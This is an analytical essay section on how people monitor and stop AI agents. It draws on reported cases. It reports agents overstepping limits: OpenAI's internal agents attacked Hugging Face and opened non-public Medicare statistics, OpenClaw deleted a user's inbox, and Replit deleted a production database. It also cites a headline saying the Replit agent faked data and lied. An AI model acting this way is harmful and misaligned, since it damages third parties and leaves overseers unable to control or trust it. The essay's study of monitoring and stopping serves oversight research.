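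He can't have read everything the agents wrote. At their peak, they produced about 1,300 lines a minute, and on May 6 alone they made 960 batches of changes between midnight and 6 a.m. After he merged the new code, 19 faults were found, even though two agents had reviewed each change and more than a million automated checks had been run. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. A person skimming the output would have had little chance of spotting these.

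Watching so closely was still worthwhile. The project used about $165,000 of processing at list prices, or roughly $10 a minute. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour (a hypothetical figure), each minute of the run was worth about six minutes of attention, compared with the 0.6 needed in the earlier example. Most users have much less to gain. Divided among 64 agents, the same spending comes to about 16 cents a minute each, or 0.1 minutes of attention. Because one bad instruction could affect all the agents, Sumner could save far more with a single look than someone supervising one agent.

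### Delays at OpenAI

Two incidents involving OpenAI's internal agents show how long a fault can remain in stored records before anyone finds it. Fortune (2026) dates the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to July 9–13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 started the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on July 20. Another agent had opened non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI learned of this in August, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), up to 55 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the security team had noted the incident by August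 12, after a retrospective review of billions of runs, and emailed the Australian agency responsible on September 10. Nobody could read all the records, since Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's wider review covers around 50 petabytes. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI later added real-time alarms, which the company says let it tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

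An alert helps only if the people who receive it judge it correctly. On June 27, 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has since written that some early signals could have led to a faster response, though that is easier to say with hindsight. Stopping that evaluation might not have prevented the later attack.

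Stopping the work also took days. OpenAI stopped the evaluation involved soon after the alert of July 19, and reported that it had shut down all work with the related family of models by July 23. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on July 29.

### Which step failed

The cases went wrong at different steps between looking and stopping:

| Case | Looked during the run? | Fault visible then? | Recognised in time? | Did the stop work? |
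|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw and the inbox | Yes | Yes, in the chat | Partly, after deletions had begun | Only at the computer |
| Replit and the database | Apparently not | Unclear | No | Too late, but the rollback worked |
| Bun, agents interfering with one another | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a redirection |
| Bun, placeholders | Yes | Yes, in the code | Yes | Yes, within hours |
| Bun, 19 later faults | At some of the output | Only as ordinary code | No | Nobody tried |
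| OpenAI, alert of June 27 | Yes, after the alert | At least in part | Not as a reason to stop | Nobody tried |
| OpenAI and Medicare | No sign of it | Yes, in the records | No | Too late |

Yue and Sumner were already watching when their runs went wrong, so neither needed a notification. The faults they caught contradicted their instructions or were plainly destructive. This fits the experiments, in which people handled obvious faults better than subtle ones.

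Even in these cases, the display may not have caused the user to act. Without the chat, Yue might still have noticed messages disappearing from her inbox, and Sumner might have discovered the lost changes when he next examined the code. They would probably have found out later, but a case report can't show how much later.

The OpenAI cases are weaker evidence about ordinary products, because the company was training and testing agents in bulk, security staff were responding to alarms, and nobody was waiting for a particular result. They do show that keeping a complete record doesn't mean someone reads it during the run.

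### Why these cases can't give rates

Newspapers will report that an agent deleted a company's database, but a developer who presses Escape when an agent opens the wrong folder has little to tell anyone. One of Pu and colleagues' participants described a stop like that only because researchers had asked about recent waits.

This can badly distort the picture. Suppose the users of some agent have 10,000 failing runs. They cancel 2,000 of them early, and in another 20 the agent deletes something valuable. If one early cancellation in 1,000 gets a public account and half of the deletions do, readers will find two stories about a timely stop and ten about a disaster. They might conclude that people usually stop agents too late, although timely cancellations were 100 times as common as deletions. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

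Collecting more stories wouldn't solve this. The AI Incident Database includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), but a collection of incidents can't show how many runs had no incident. Estimating how often people stop runs that are failing would also require knowing how many runs failed and how many of those had a user watching.

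Fame also affects which cases become public. Yue's job made her mistake newsworthy, and Lemkin already had an audience. Sumner's account probably reached the public because his project succeeded and his employer sells the agent he used. He hadn't expected it to work, and if he had given up after a few days, he might never have described the faults he caught.

Mistaken cancellations are even less likely to appear in case reports, since users rarely learn of the mistake. Successful unattended runs are also missing, because few people write about leaving an agent alone and getting a decent result.

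None of these cases involves a deep research tool. A poor report from such a tool can waste half an hour without deleting anything, and the reader may not notice its flaws.
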